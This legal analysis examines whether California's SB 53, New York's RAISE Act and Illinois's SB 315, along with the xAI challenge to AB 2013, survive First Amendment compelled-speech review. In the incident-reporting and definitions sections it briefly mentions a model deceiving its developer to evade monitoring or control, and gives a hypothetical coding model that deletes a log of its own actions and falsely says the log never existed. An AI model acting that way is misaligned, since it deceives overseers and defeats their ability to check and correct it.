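New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the act's original text with a version that repeats most of California's wording.

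Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendment after the Senate vote. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The three states' laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template", but differ in details that matter here.

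| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | As in California |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
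| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the acts set no comparable fine for breaking them.

Illinois seems to require release reports a year before it requires frameworks, even though a large developer's report must summarize assessments made under a framework. But a large developer will probably already have written a framework for California.

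### Does any of these laws require a test?

None of the three laws has a section that simply requires developers to test their models. AGORA's summary of SB 53 lists assessing catastrophic risks as a duty, but the law imposes it indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds, and the release report must summarize assessments made under that framework. The summaries for the Office of Emergency Services cover "any" assessment of internal use, so on a literal reading, a company that had made none would have nothing to send.

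A developer probably couldn't comply by publishing a framework that said the company did no testing or other assessment. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document without any method of assessing risk arguably doesn't meet that definition, so the company could face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant one. New York also requires detail, which makes an empty framework even harder to defend.

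But the laws let each company decide how hard its staff must try to get dangerous help from a model, what score is too high, and what to do about a high score. One developer could promise a month of testing by experts, and another an afternoon of automated questions.

Once a large developer promises in its framework to run a test, it has to run it. California can fine the developer for breaking its own framework even if it openly admits that it skipped the test. The laws therefore require testing much as a law could require exercise by making people publish a training plan and follow it.

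### One test, from the laboratory to the website

Suppose a large developer's framework says the company will check before each release whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff give the model 200 written questions about laboratory problems in work with dangerous viruses. Specialists who took the same test earlier averaged 90 correct answers.

Running the test is an act. Staff use words when they enter questions and mark answers, but the company isn't telling the public or the government anything. A law that required only the test would resemble one requiring a carmaker to crash-test its cars. The 2024 panel did not rule on that kind of duty, but it is hard to see what statement such a law would compel.

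Testing a model produces a fact once someone records the score, say 124 out of 200. A law that makes the company report that score compels a statement, which is enough to trigger First Amendment review under the 2024 ruling. The score involves some judgment, because somebody chose the questions and decided which answers were right. Still, two people who disagree completely about how dangerous the model is can agree that it scored 124.

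The company moves from fact to opinion when it says what the score means. The model beat the specialists on a written test, but that test can't show whether a beginner with the model's help could do the physical work. The company can't ethically test this by asking beginners to make a weapon. Biologists could reasonably disagree about whether the same score shows that the model gives "expert-level assistance", the phrase all three laws use.

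The company also has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If its filters stop 98% of dangerous requests in testing, whether the other 2% matters depends partly on how persistent attackers will be, which is another prediction. It also depends on how much danger is worth accepting for the good the model might do in medicine. More testing could improve the prediction, but it can't determine how much danger to accept.

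A company that publishes the sentence "we consider the remaining risk acceptable" is stating an opinion. A law requiring it to say whether it finds the remaining risk acceptable would look quite similar to the Design Code's assessment duty, although the company would be judging its own product rather than what other people post.

SB 53 stops a little short of requiring a company to declare that its model is safe enough. The release report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and a company could try to satisfy this by giving the score and listing its safeguards. But the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm, and readers can't tell from a score alone whether such a risk exists. A cautious lawyer would probably advise adding a sentence about what the score means, which would be a statement of opinion.

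#### What a threshold changes

Developers can make their release reports more factual by setting thresholds in advance. If the framework requires extra safeguards for any score above 110, a report that the model scored 124 and crossed the threshold is a factual statement that anyone with the test results can check.

Choosing 110 as the threshold still required a judgment about how much capability is too much. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it defines its thresholds, so that judgment appears in the framework instead of the release report. This could reduce the burden, because the company would have to state its judgment only when it wrote or changed the framework, not every time it released a model.

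### Applying the conduct defense

The conduct defense works best when the required words closely track a rule about conduct, as a record of hours worked tracks a minimum wage. By that measure, the duties in the three laws range from plain regulation of conduct to plain regulation of speech. (The Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so those courts could sort the duties differently.)

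| Duty | What it involves | Conduct defense |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the tests and safeguards promised in the framework | Acts | Strong |
| Write the framework | Instructions to staff, with some opinions | Mixed |
| Publish the framework | A statement | Weak |
| Publish basic product details | Facts | Weak |
| Summarize risk assessments, for the public or the state | Facts and opinions | Better for facts showing that the developer followed its framework |
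| Report incidents | Mostly facts | Uncertain |
| Register with the state | Facts | Fairly strong |
| Have an independent audit | Acts, then an auditor's opinions | Strong for access, weaker for publication |
| Make no false or misleading statements | A limit on speech | Doesn't fit |

#### Writing and publishing a framework

A safety framework is partly a set of orders to the company's own staff, such as not to release a model until the biology team has finished its tests. An airline's preflight checklist works the same way. If a state required only written procedures, it could plausibly argue that the writing was a means of running the business safely, much as *Giboney* treats language as a means of carrying out conduct.

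This argument is harder to make for publication, since a company can follow a safety protocol without publishing it, just as pilots can follow a checklist that passengers never see. Some of the required content also seems meant for outsiders, because an engineer can run a test without an account of how the company incorporates national and international standards.

California could answer that the state learns what a company has promised from its published framework. SB 53 doesn't require developers to file their frameworks with the Attorney General, so he might not otherwise know when a company had violated its own. But confidential filing would also solve that problem. New York's law expressly lets the state office that administers it consider a rule requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

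#### Product details and registration

A model's release date and the list of languages it supports aren't incidental to any conduct rule in SB 53, so the conduct defense probably fails for these details. California would then have to justify requiring companies to disclose them, but this should cause little trouble, since the state could easily justify asking a company when it released a product.

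Registration in New York and Illinois is more closely tied to conduct. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement giving its names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. This looks like ordinary business registration, which identifies who is carrying on a regulated activity. New York's office can also consider additional reporting and publication requirements. If it later required developers to give opinions, it would need a defense beyond the one for registration.

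#### Incidents

An incident report describes something that has happened, such as a theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) that leads to a death. The three laws don't make it an offense to suffer an incident, so the report doesn't track a prohibition as a time sheet does. It is meant to help the authorities respond. A state might do better to compare it with the accident and injury reports that other industries have long filed than to rely on the conduct defense.

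The content of an incident report is mostly factual: the date, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. But the report must also explain why the event qualifies, which can require judgment. For example, an event qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

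Suppose a coding model deletes a log of its own actions and reports that the log was never created. Some of the company's researchers might call this deception, while others might call it an ordinary error. They would then have to agree on whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe. In New York and Illinois, they would have little time to do so, because the company has 72 hours to report an incident once it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

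#### False statements

The ban on false and misleading statements about catastrophic risk limits what companies say but doesn't compel them to speak. Because it limits speech by subject, the conduct defense doesn't apply, and a state would have to defend the ban as it defends laws against fraud and deceptive advertising.

The ban covers required reports and also voluntary speech on a subject of public debate, which none of the reporting duties regulates directly. All three laws exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a large developer's chief executive sincerely but unreasonably told an interviewer that a model posed no catastrophic risk, the exemption might not apply, and the developer could face a penalty.

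A large developer must publish its assessment results, and it may have to defend them in court if the Attorney General thinks they are misleading. This adds little burden to reporting the score of 124, but it gives the company a reason to say as little as it can about what the score means.

### Independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises without taking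 copies.

A duty to hire an auditor and give it access to files regulates acts. A developer that lets an auditor see its test logs isn't expressing a view about safety, just as a restaurant isn't when it lets a health inspector into its kitchen. SB 53 instead compels a statement, because it requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators but doesn't require it to use any.

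The auditor then has to write a report that includes:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the law on frameworks and disclosures;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority;
- the methods the auditor used, and how it handled conflicts of interest.

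In the biology example, the auditor would check whether the company ran the 200 questions and applied the safeguards it promised in its framework for a score above 110. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether 110 was a sensible threshold or whether the model is dangerous. For much of the report, the requirement is therefore close to a rule about conduct, though the assessment of internal controls clearly involves opinion.

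The opinions in the audit report belong to the auditor, who took the job voluntarily and for pay. The First Amendment problem is that, within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings on its own website. A developer might have to publish a finding that it broke its own framework, along with advice it thinks is foolish.

*Beeman*, the pharmacy-price case under California's constitution, gives Illinois some support, although the companies in that case had to pass on only statistics, not criticism of themselves. Illinois can also argue that few readers would mistake a report signed by an outside auditor for the company's own view, and that the company is free to publish a reply. The summary is more vulnerable to challenge because the developer has to put the findings in its own words. Illinois officials also receive the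 redacted report, so the state could presumably publish it itself instead of making the developer do it.

How much the audit helps the state also depends on what the auditor checks. Much of the section it covers requires developers to write and publish documents, so part of the auditor's work is to confirm that these exist and are complete. The auditor checks conduct when determining whether the developer followed its framework. A New York State Senate bill on third-party verification focuses on that task, since it defines a verifier as someone hired to check compliance with the framework.

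### Why a lighter law may be easier to attack

If other courts use the 2024 panel's "primary effect" test, a law that mostly requires publication is in a weak position, because it regulates little conduct that its reports could be incidental to. A law with binding safety standards regulates more of that conduct.

California has written both kinds of duty. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. It covered models that exceeded the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and build in the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would also have imposed a duty of reasonable care and banned the release of any model that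 posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

SB 1047 also dealt more directly with testing. Developers' written safety protocols would have had to include a procedure for evaluating whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and a later California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to perform risk assessments. According to the law firm Pillsbury, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

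SB 1047 also required developers to produce documents, including a published protocol, a statement of compliance and an annual audit report, but much of their content concerned rules the state had made. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care if successfully implemented. In the biology example, the score of 124 would have been evidence of whether the company could lawfully release the model. Under SB 53, a score makes a release unlawful only if the company's own framework rules out release at that score.

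A challenger could also quote the legislature against SB 53. The bill's findings state an intent "to create more transparency" and add that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but the law imposes no general duty of due care. A legislative analysis summarizes the main obligations as publishing frameworks, disclosing transparency reports and reporting incidents (California Legislature, 2025).

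New York's law changed in the same direction. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that an earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act has no such ban.

Legislators who removed binding rules made their laws less demanding for developers but easier to attack as compelled speech. SB 1047 was therefore easier than SB 53 to defend as a regulation of conduct. SB 53 might still be easier to defend overall because it demands less of developers, which helps the state if a court goes on to weigh the law's burdens against its benefits.

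The 2024 panel's objection to bundling speech duties with conduct rules would also have applied to SB 1047. But California would have had a better argument than it had for the Design Code, because SB 1047's protocol and its release ban covered the same harms.

A ban on releasing a model could itself raise a First Amendment problem if the model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also expect courts to allow the government to require approval before release, even if those courts treat the requirement as a prior restraint (a rule that stops speech before it happens). These are predictions about unsettled law. If a court held that releasing weights was protected speech, SB 1047's central rule would no longer simply regulate conduct, and it would be harder to call reports about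 compliance incidental to regulating conduct.

### A rule that the developer writes

California has a good argument that SB 53 regulates acts as well as statements. A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, and failing to comply is a separate violation. Suppose the company in the biology example releases its model without running the promised test and discloses this in its release report. The state can still seek a fine of up to $1 million for releasing the model untested.

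On this view, the release report, like a time sheet, records what was done. It summarizes the assessments the company made under its framework, so the Attorney General can compare what the company did with what it promised. SB 53's wording also helps the state. It puts the duties to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework in one sentence, so a court that considers the provision as a whole can't easily say that it only compels speech.

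One objection is that the company writes the rule. A wage law sets the minimum wage, but SB 53 sets no maximum score for the biology test. If a framework says only that senior managers will review the results and decide whether to release the model, almost any decision they make after a review would comply. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the justification is another statement the law compels.

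The order of events is also a problem for the state. In *FAIR*, the emails followed from an existing rule requiring equal treatment of recruiters, whereas SB 53 requires the company to speak before there is a detailed rule for it to obey.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the state's reply. The law often holds businesses to rules they have written themselves. A shop that promises refunds within 30 days has to pay them, and nobody thinks a court enforcing the promise is punishing speech. The same reasoning supports penalizing a company for breaking its safety framework, but not requiring it to write one, because the shop chose to offer refunds. The chemical plants that file risk management plans are a closer comparison, but their operators have separate duties to prevent accidents, and SB 53 imposes no equivalent duties.

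California's reply is therefore most convincing for the parts of a release report that show whether the developer kept its promises: which tests it ran, whether a score crossed a threshold, which safeguards it then applied, and whether outside evaluators took part. It is much less convincing for the developer's explanation of why it chose 110 as its threshold, or its view of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the developer can keep every promise in its framework whatever it thinks about those questions. California would need to justify compelling those statements.

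The strength of the conduct defense could also vary by developer. A penalty for broken promises gives a company's lawyers a reason to make the promises vague, and a vague framework leaves less conduct for the reports to track. California would then have a weaker argument against developers that had promised less. New York is slightly better placed to prevent this because it requires detail.

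## Would AI safety reports get the lighter review given to commercial disclosures?

If the conduct defense fails, a state will probably argue that a safety report is commercial speech. The reporting duty would then face the intermediate *Central Hudson* test or the lenient *Zauderer* test instead of strict scrutiny. No court seems to have decided whether an AI safety report counts as commercial speech. In the closest case so far, *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's AI company xAI is trying to stop California from enforcing a training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), against it.

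### What developers must say about their data

AB 2013 covers anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, whether free or paid, if the system came out in 2022 or later. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, which appear in the extracts from the court's order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

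Most of the topics are plain facts, such as who owns the data, roughly how many data points there are, when the developer collected them, and whether it bought or licensed them. The developer must also say whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. Only two topics require some explanation: how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and why the developer cleaned or modified them.

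An illustrator who suspects that Grok was trained on one of her drawings might find a dataset's source and dates in the summary. But the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security, for operating aircraft, or for national defense. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026), a scholar at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the law has no enforcement provision, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law. Sokhansanj added that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, and that OpenAI's was especially general.

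### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked for a preliminary injunction on 16 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It claimed that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, is too vague, and compels speech. The speech claim concerns only how the law applies to xAI, so it isn't a facial challenge.

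In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It argued that the law is content-based because it makes xAI disclose particular facts about its models, and that the First Amendment protects a speaker's choice not to state a fact. It also argued that the law favors some viewpoints, because it lets developers of military AI keep their data secret but not developers of creative-writing AI, and because the bill, according to a legislative analysis, would help "identify and mitigate biases". On this theory, California wanted to influence models' output by making developers disclose their training data.

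xAI added that the law would fail a milder test too, because summaries of datasets help rivals copy a model and tell customers very little. Customers, it said, learn far more from reports by people who have tested the model. xAI publishes "model cards" about its models' outputs for that reason. It also observed that AB 2013 "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers" of using AI.

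Those remarks helped xAI's argument about training data, but if a developer challenged SB 53, California could quote xAI to show that customers find the kind of information in a release report useful.

### Why Judge Bernal refused the injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for the Central District of California, ruled for the state on 4 March 2026. He thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit has allowed states to compel disclosure of information about "actual or potential" transactions, even when the required statement doesn't offer anything for sale. Bernal reasoned that facts about training data can help people decide which model to rely on. They might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data, and he saw nothing political in that.

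Bernal rejected the theory that California was targeting xAI's viewpoint. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but it came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator. Some people may choose a model for its perceived politics, but Bernal thought they were entitled to, and the law did not dictate what developers' models should say.

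Bernal then had to choose a test. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which is what *Zauderer* review requires. He applied *Central Hudson* anyway, because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside rules against misleading advertising, and AB 2013 isn't such a rule. (The order attributes the proposal to use *Zauderer* to xAI. That is odd, since xAI's motion asked for strict scrutiny and didn't cite the case.)

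xAI hadn't shown enough to win under *Central Hudson* at this stage. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he did not hold that the law passes the test. Evidence might later show that the summaries help little with important decisions, or that California demanded more than it needed. He also noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest. He thought xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but not a likelihood.

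That warning reflects the test he chose. Most disclosure laws survive when courts apply *Zauderer*, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026). Under *Central Hudson*, a company can more easily argue that a legislature required too much disclosure.

### How far does *Zauderer* reach?

Sokhansanj and Arnold found that courts disagree about when the lighter *Zauderer* test applies. Some apply it to compelled commercial speech regardless of the state's purpose, and use the stricter *Central Hudson* test only for laws that restrict speech. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception to *Central Hudson*, or avoid the issue by upholding a law under the stricter test. A minority would use *Zauderer* only for disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

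Bernal came close to the minority view, which is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's decision on Berkeley's phone notice. The Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to that notice even though Berkeley wanted to inform people about radiation, not to correct misleading advertisements. Bernal relied on *Milavetz*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court mentioned that it had once used *Central Hudson* for advertisements that weren't inherently misleading. But that earlier case was about limits on what lawyers could advertise, so it offers little guidance on a duty to disclose.

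xAI wants the minority view to become the national rule. When the drug industry asked the Supreme Court to review the Ninth Circuit's *Stolfi* decision, the company supported it in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). On its account, commercial speech "does no more than propose a commercial transaction". The lighter tests apply only to a business that has already chosen to advertise, so a law that makes a silent company speak "is just compelling speech" and typically faces strict scrutiny.

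Otherwise, xAI warned, a state could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work. Its list of information that consumers might want and companies might prefer to keep private includes "what internal analysis shows about a product's efficacy and its flaws". A large developer's release report under SB 53 would contain a good deal of this kind of analysis.

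The worry about Rolex is reasonable, but a court wouldn't uphold a disclosure law just because the required statement is commercial. The state would still need a substantial interest in the junior bankers' hours, and the law could be no broader than necessary. The conflict minerals label failed that sort of review.

In a footnote, xAI acknowledged that "health and safety warnings" may also qualify for *Zauderer* review because of their long history. California could argue that AI safety reports fit that exception. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) note in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that Congress made drug companies disclose side effects after thalidomide caused birth defects, and that carmakers must report safety defects, so there is a tradition of requiring information about dangerous new products. But a warning usually tells people how to protect themselves. A summary of a biology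 test doesn't tell customers how to use the model safely, so the exception would fit a warning label better than a risk report.

### The appeal

xAI appealed, and in May 2026 it told the Ninth Circuit that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in giving the public transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. The state wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal applied, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

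The fullest available argument for that test comes from a brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined. They called AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". They argued that the usual definition of commercial speech fits compelled disclosures poorly because judges developed it for voluntary advertising. They said the people who need the information include parents who worry that a chatbot was trained on data containing child sexual abuse material, and financial advisers who must understand their tools well enough to meet their duties to clients. S.T.O.P., a privacy group that signed the brief, says the brief relies on the state's interests in consumer protection, public health, child safety and privacy.

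A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 18 November, nine days after the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling, and appeared skeptical of xAI's position, according to Atkins. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November.

The judges could rule for California because xAI hasn't shown it is likely to succeed, and leave open whether *Zauderer* applies, as the majorities did in *Stolfi* and the climate case. A ruling for xAI under strict scrutiny would be far more disruptive. Transformer reports fears that it could threaten nearly any disclosure law, including SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the same brief, said xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but thought the consequences would be severe.

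### Does a safety report help anyone choose a model?

On Bernal's reasoning, the release reports that SB 53 requires give buyers information about a potential transaction. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patient records, for example, can use the reports to compare how large developers tested their models and whether outsiders took part. If one developer reports that its model sometimes deceives the people supervising it, the hospital may buy from another.

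By contrast, an accountant who wants help with letters to clients gets the same letters whether or not the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Berkeley's notice concerned a possible risk to phone buyers' own bodies, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't the developer's customers. The accountant may care very much about the danger, but more as a citizen than as a buyer.

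Supporters of transparency often appeal to people's interests as consumers and as citizens. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech organization's brief, says transparency laws help people decide "as both consumers and citizens". A challenger would agree that the disclosures address citizens, and would argue that a statement to citizens about a public danger is political speech, or at least not commercial speech.

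But some buyers and investors care about harm to other people, and courts have sometimes taken this into account. The majority in the climate disclosure case treated a company's own emissions as commercial information even though they harm everyone. So California could argue that a release report informs buyers and also protects the public.

Under the same ruling, this argument may not cover everything in a safety report. A developer's test results and safeguards are facts about its own product, but its estimate of how many attackers will try to get around those safeguards is largely a prediction about what other people will do. That makes the estimate more like the reports on suppliers' emissions and climate risk that the Ninth Circuit blocked.

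#### Models that nobody can buy

The confidential summaries about internal use that SB 53 requires are harder to call commercial. If a developer builds a model to help its engineers write code and has no plan to sell it, there is no buyer to inform, and the developer's customers couldn't read the summary anyway.

*Stolfi* gives California little support. The drug manufacturers in that case also reported to an agency, but their reports were about drugs already on the market, and Oregon published most of the information. California could argue that the developer might sell the model one day, but that reads "potential transaction" very broadly.

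The state would do better to compare these summaries to the routine government reports in *Full Value Advisors*, which got light review without a court needing to call them commercial. Oregon's approach in *Stolfi* would also help the state, because it applies strict scrutiny to a report to an agency only if the report is political or ideological. If the Ninth Circuit instead held that every non-commercial report faces strict scrutiny, the summaries that reveal least to the public would be among the hardest to defend.

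### Is AI risk a controversial subject?

Experts disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In the Ninth Circuit's cases on glyphosate and acrylamide, scientific disagreement was enough to make a cancer warning controversial. If California made developers print "this model could cause mass casualties", the warning would probably fail the *Zauderer* test for the same reason.

Because SB 53 doesn't dictate a warning, a developer who considers the danger remote can say so, whereas the weedkiller companies had to convey a warning they disagreed with. The court upheld Berkeley's phone notice partly because it was literally true, which also helps California defend a duty to publish a bare test score.

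The state's difficulty is that the 2024 panel refused to apply *Zauderer* to the Design Code's assessments, even though those also let companies reach their own conclusions. The panel objected to making companies state any opinion on the subject.

The requirement that a disclosure be "factual" may matter more than the requirement that it be "uncontroversial". A test score is a fact even if experts disagree about what it means, but a developer's statement that its filters will probably stop a determined attacker is a prediction, even if every expert agrees with it. Courts could therefore review much of a release report without deciding whether AI risk is controversial.

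Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest another reading of the cases, in which judges seem more suspicious of disclosures that make a product look harmful or undercut the company's own message than of those that explain how the product works. They don't claim this is a formal rule. Safety reports would contain both kinds of disclosure, since a list of safeguards makes a developer look careful, but a finding that its model gives expert-level help with weapons does the opposite.

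California could reply that leading developers already publish documents about how their models perform. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cited such documents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in its brief's discussion of burden. These documents are good evidence that publication is practical, but weaker evidence that the First Amendment allows the state to require it, because a company does not give up its right to stay silent by choosing to publish.

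### Policies in the developer's own terms

Allon Kedem, an appellate lawyer interviewed in a16z's *AI and the First Amendment*, explained why California's reporting laws for social media failed. (a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.) He said that defining harmful speech or hate speech is usually not neutral, and that making a company describe its policies in language the government chose was "itself a change of their message".

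SB 53 leaves the tests, thresholds and wording to the developer. The *X Corp.* panel also suggested that a state could require platforms to disclose their existing moderation policies. California could similarly describe a safety framework as a policy the company already has and only needs to publish. xAI posted a frontier AI framework on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013.

This argument is strong but has two weaknesses. First, the state still chooses the ten topics, so a developer that sees no danger in using models inside the company must still explain how it approaches that danger. Second, a company without a framework has no existing policy to disclose, so the law makes it create one.

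An opinion also does not become commercial speech just because a company has written it into a policy. The *X Corp.* panel said so in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, reasoning that otherwise almost any disclosure about a business's activities would count as commercial. So a developer that writes in its own terms may avoid repeating the state's message, but its explanation of why it chose a threshold is still an opinion.

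Letting a company choose its own words can even make the speech problem worse. William Jay, another of the lawyers a16z interviewed, thought challenges to government warning labels would be the weakest, because a label is clearly the government's message and doesn't make the company say things it might disagree with. Readers would take a developer's signed account of its own risks as the developer's own message.

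If the Ninth Circuit follows its recent decisions, the parts of these documents would probably divide as follows:

| Required statement | Commercial speech? | Purely factual and uncontroversial? | Likely review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, safeguards and outside testing of a model on sale | Probably | Probably | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| Framework's procedures | Arguably | Mostly | *Central Hudson*, if commercial |
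| Reasons for choosing a threshold | Doubtful | No | *Central Hudson* or strict |
| View on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Doubtful | No | *Central Hudson* or strict |
| Confidential summary about internal use | Probably not | Partly | Unsettled |

### When a safeguard limits what the model says

A developer might try to bring its case closer to *X Corp.* by arguing that a safety report concerns speech, because many safeguards stop a model from answering. In the *X Corp.* appeal, FIRE (2024), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argued that the reporting law's express purpose was to pressure platforms into changing their moderation policies. SB 53's reports could create similar pressure, since a developer that must publish its safeguards may prefer to announce that its model refuses more questions about viruses.

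The strength of this argument depends partly on whether a model's answers express anything on the developer's behalf. Paul Mezzina, also speaking to a16z, compared the issue to a radio station that plays the top 40 songs. Its formula for choosing music is crude, but he thought courts would probably object if the government ordered it to play classical music every hour. He expected developers to argue that their design choices deserve similar protection, and their opponents to answer that developers are only building a machine.

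Kedem pointed out that developers often can't explain why a model picked one word over another, which makes it hard to call that word their choice. But he thought a rule against reproducing song lyrics was a deliberate choice. A filter for dangerous biology questions is also a deliberate choice, so the developers' First Amendment claim is strongest for the safeguards a safety report must describe.

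Even so, requiring a developer to describe a filter is different from requiring it to install one. SB 53 doesn't specify which questions a model must refuse, and much of a developer's framework covers matters such as security and outside evaluation, where public pressure would change the company's conduct rather than its model's output. FIRE's objection was to a law about lawful posts on divisive subjects, and it would apply much better to an AI law that made developers report how their models handle hate speech or misinformation.

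### How much of a burden is too much?

Under *Zauderer*, a disclosure requirement also must not be unduly burdensome. Safety laws have an advantage over AB 2013 on this point. One of xAI's complaints was that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential, while SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj noted. a16z raised the concern that disclosure duties can make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones, but this objection is weaker against SB 53 because its most demanding duties apply only to large developers.

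## Does it matter that the harms are catastrophic?

SB 53 and the Design Code address different kinds of harm and very different amounts of it. The Design Code was largely about children seeing or hearing things that might hurt them, while SB 53 is about mass death, serious injury and huge financial losses. The kind of harm and its scale matter for different reasons, so the higher stakes alone don't show that the 2024 ruling can't apply.

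The 2024 panel applied the First Amendment partly because, in its view, the reporting duty turned companies into censors. Whether another reporting duty does the same depends partly on the kind of harm it covers. The size of the harm affects whether the state can justify the duty once the First Amendment applies. Neither the kind nor the size of the harm changes the panel's other reason, that requiring a company to give its opinion compels speech, whether the opinion is about nerve gas or bullying.

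### What California counts as a catastrophe

Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk has to meet a test of size and a test of cause. The size test requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

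- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

(The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the size test and these behaviors as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is.)

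If a chatbot convinced millions of people of a false rumor and the rumor started a deadly riot, that alone would not meet the definition. Something like the teenager's post about a breakup that worried the ACLU in the Design Code case would not meet it either.

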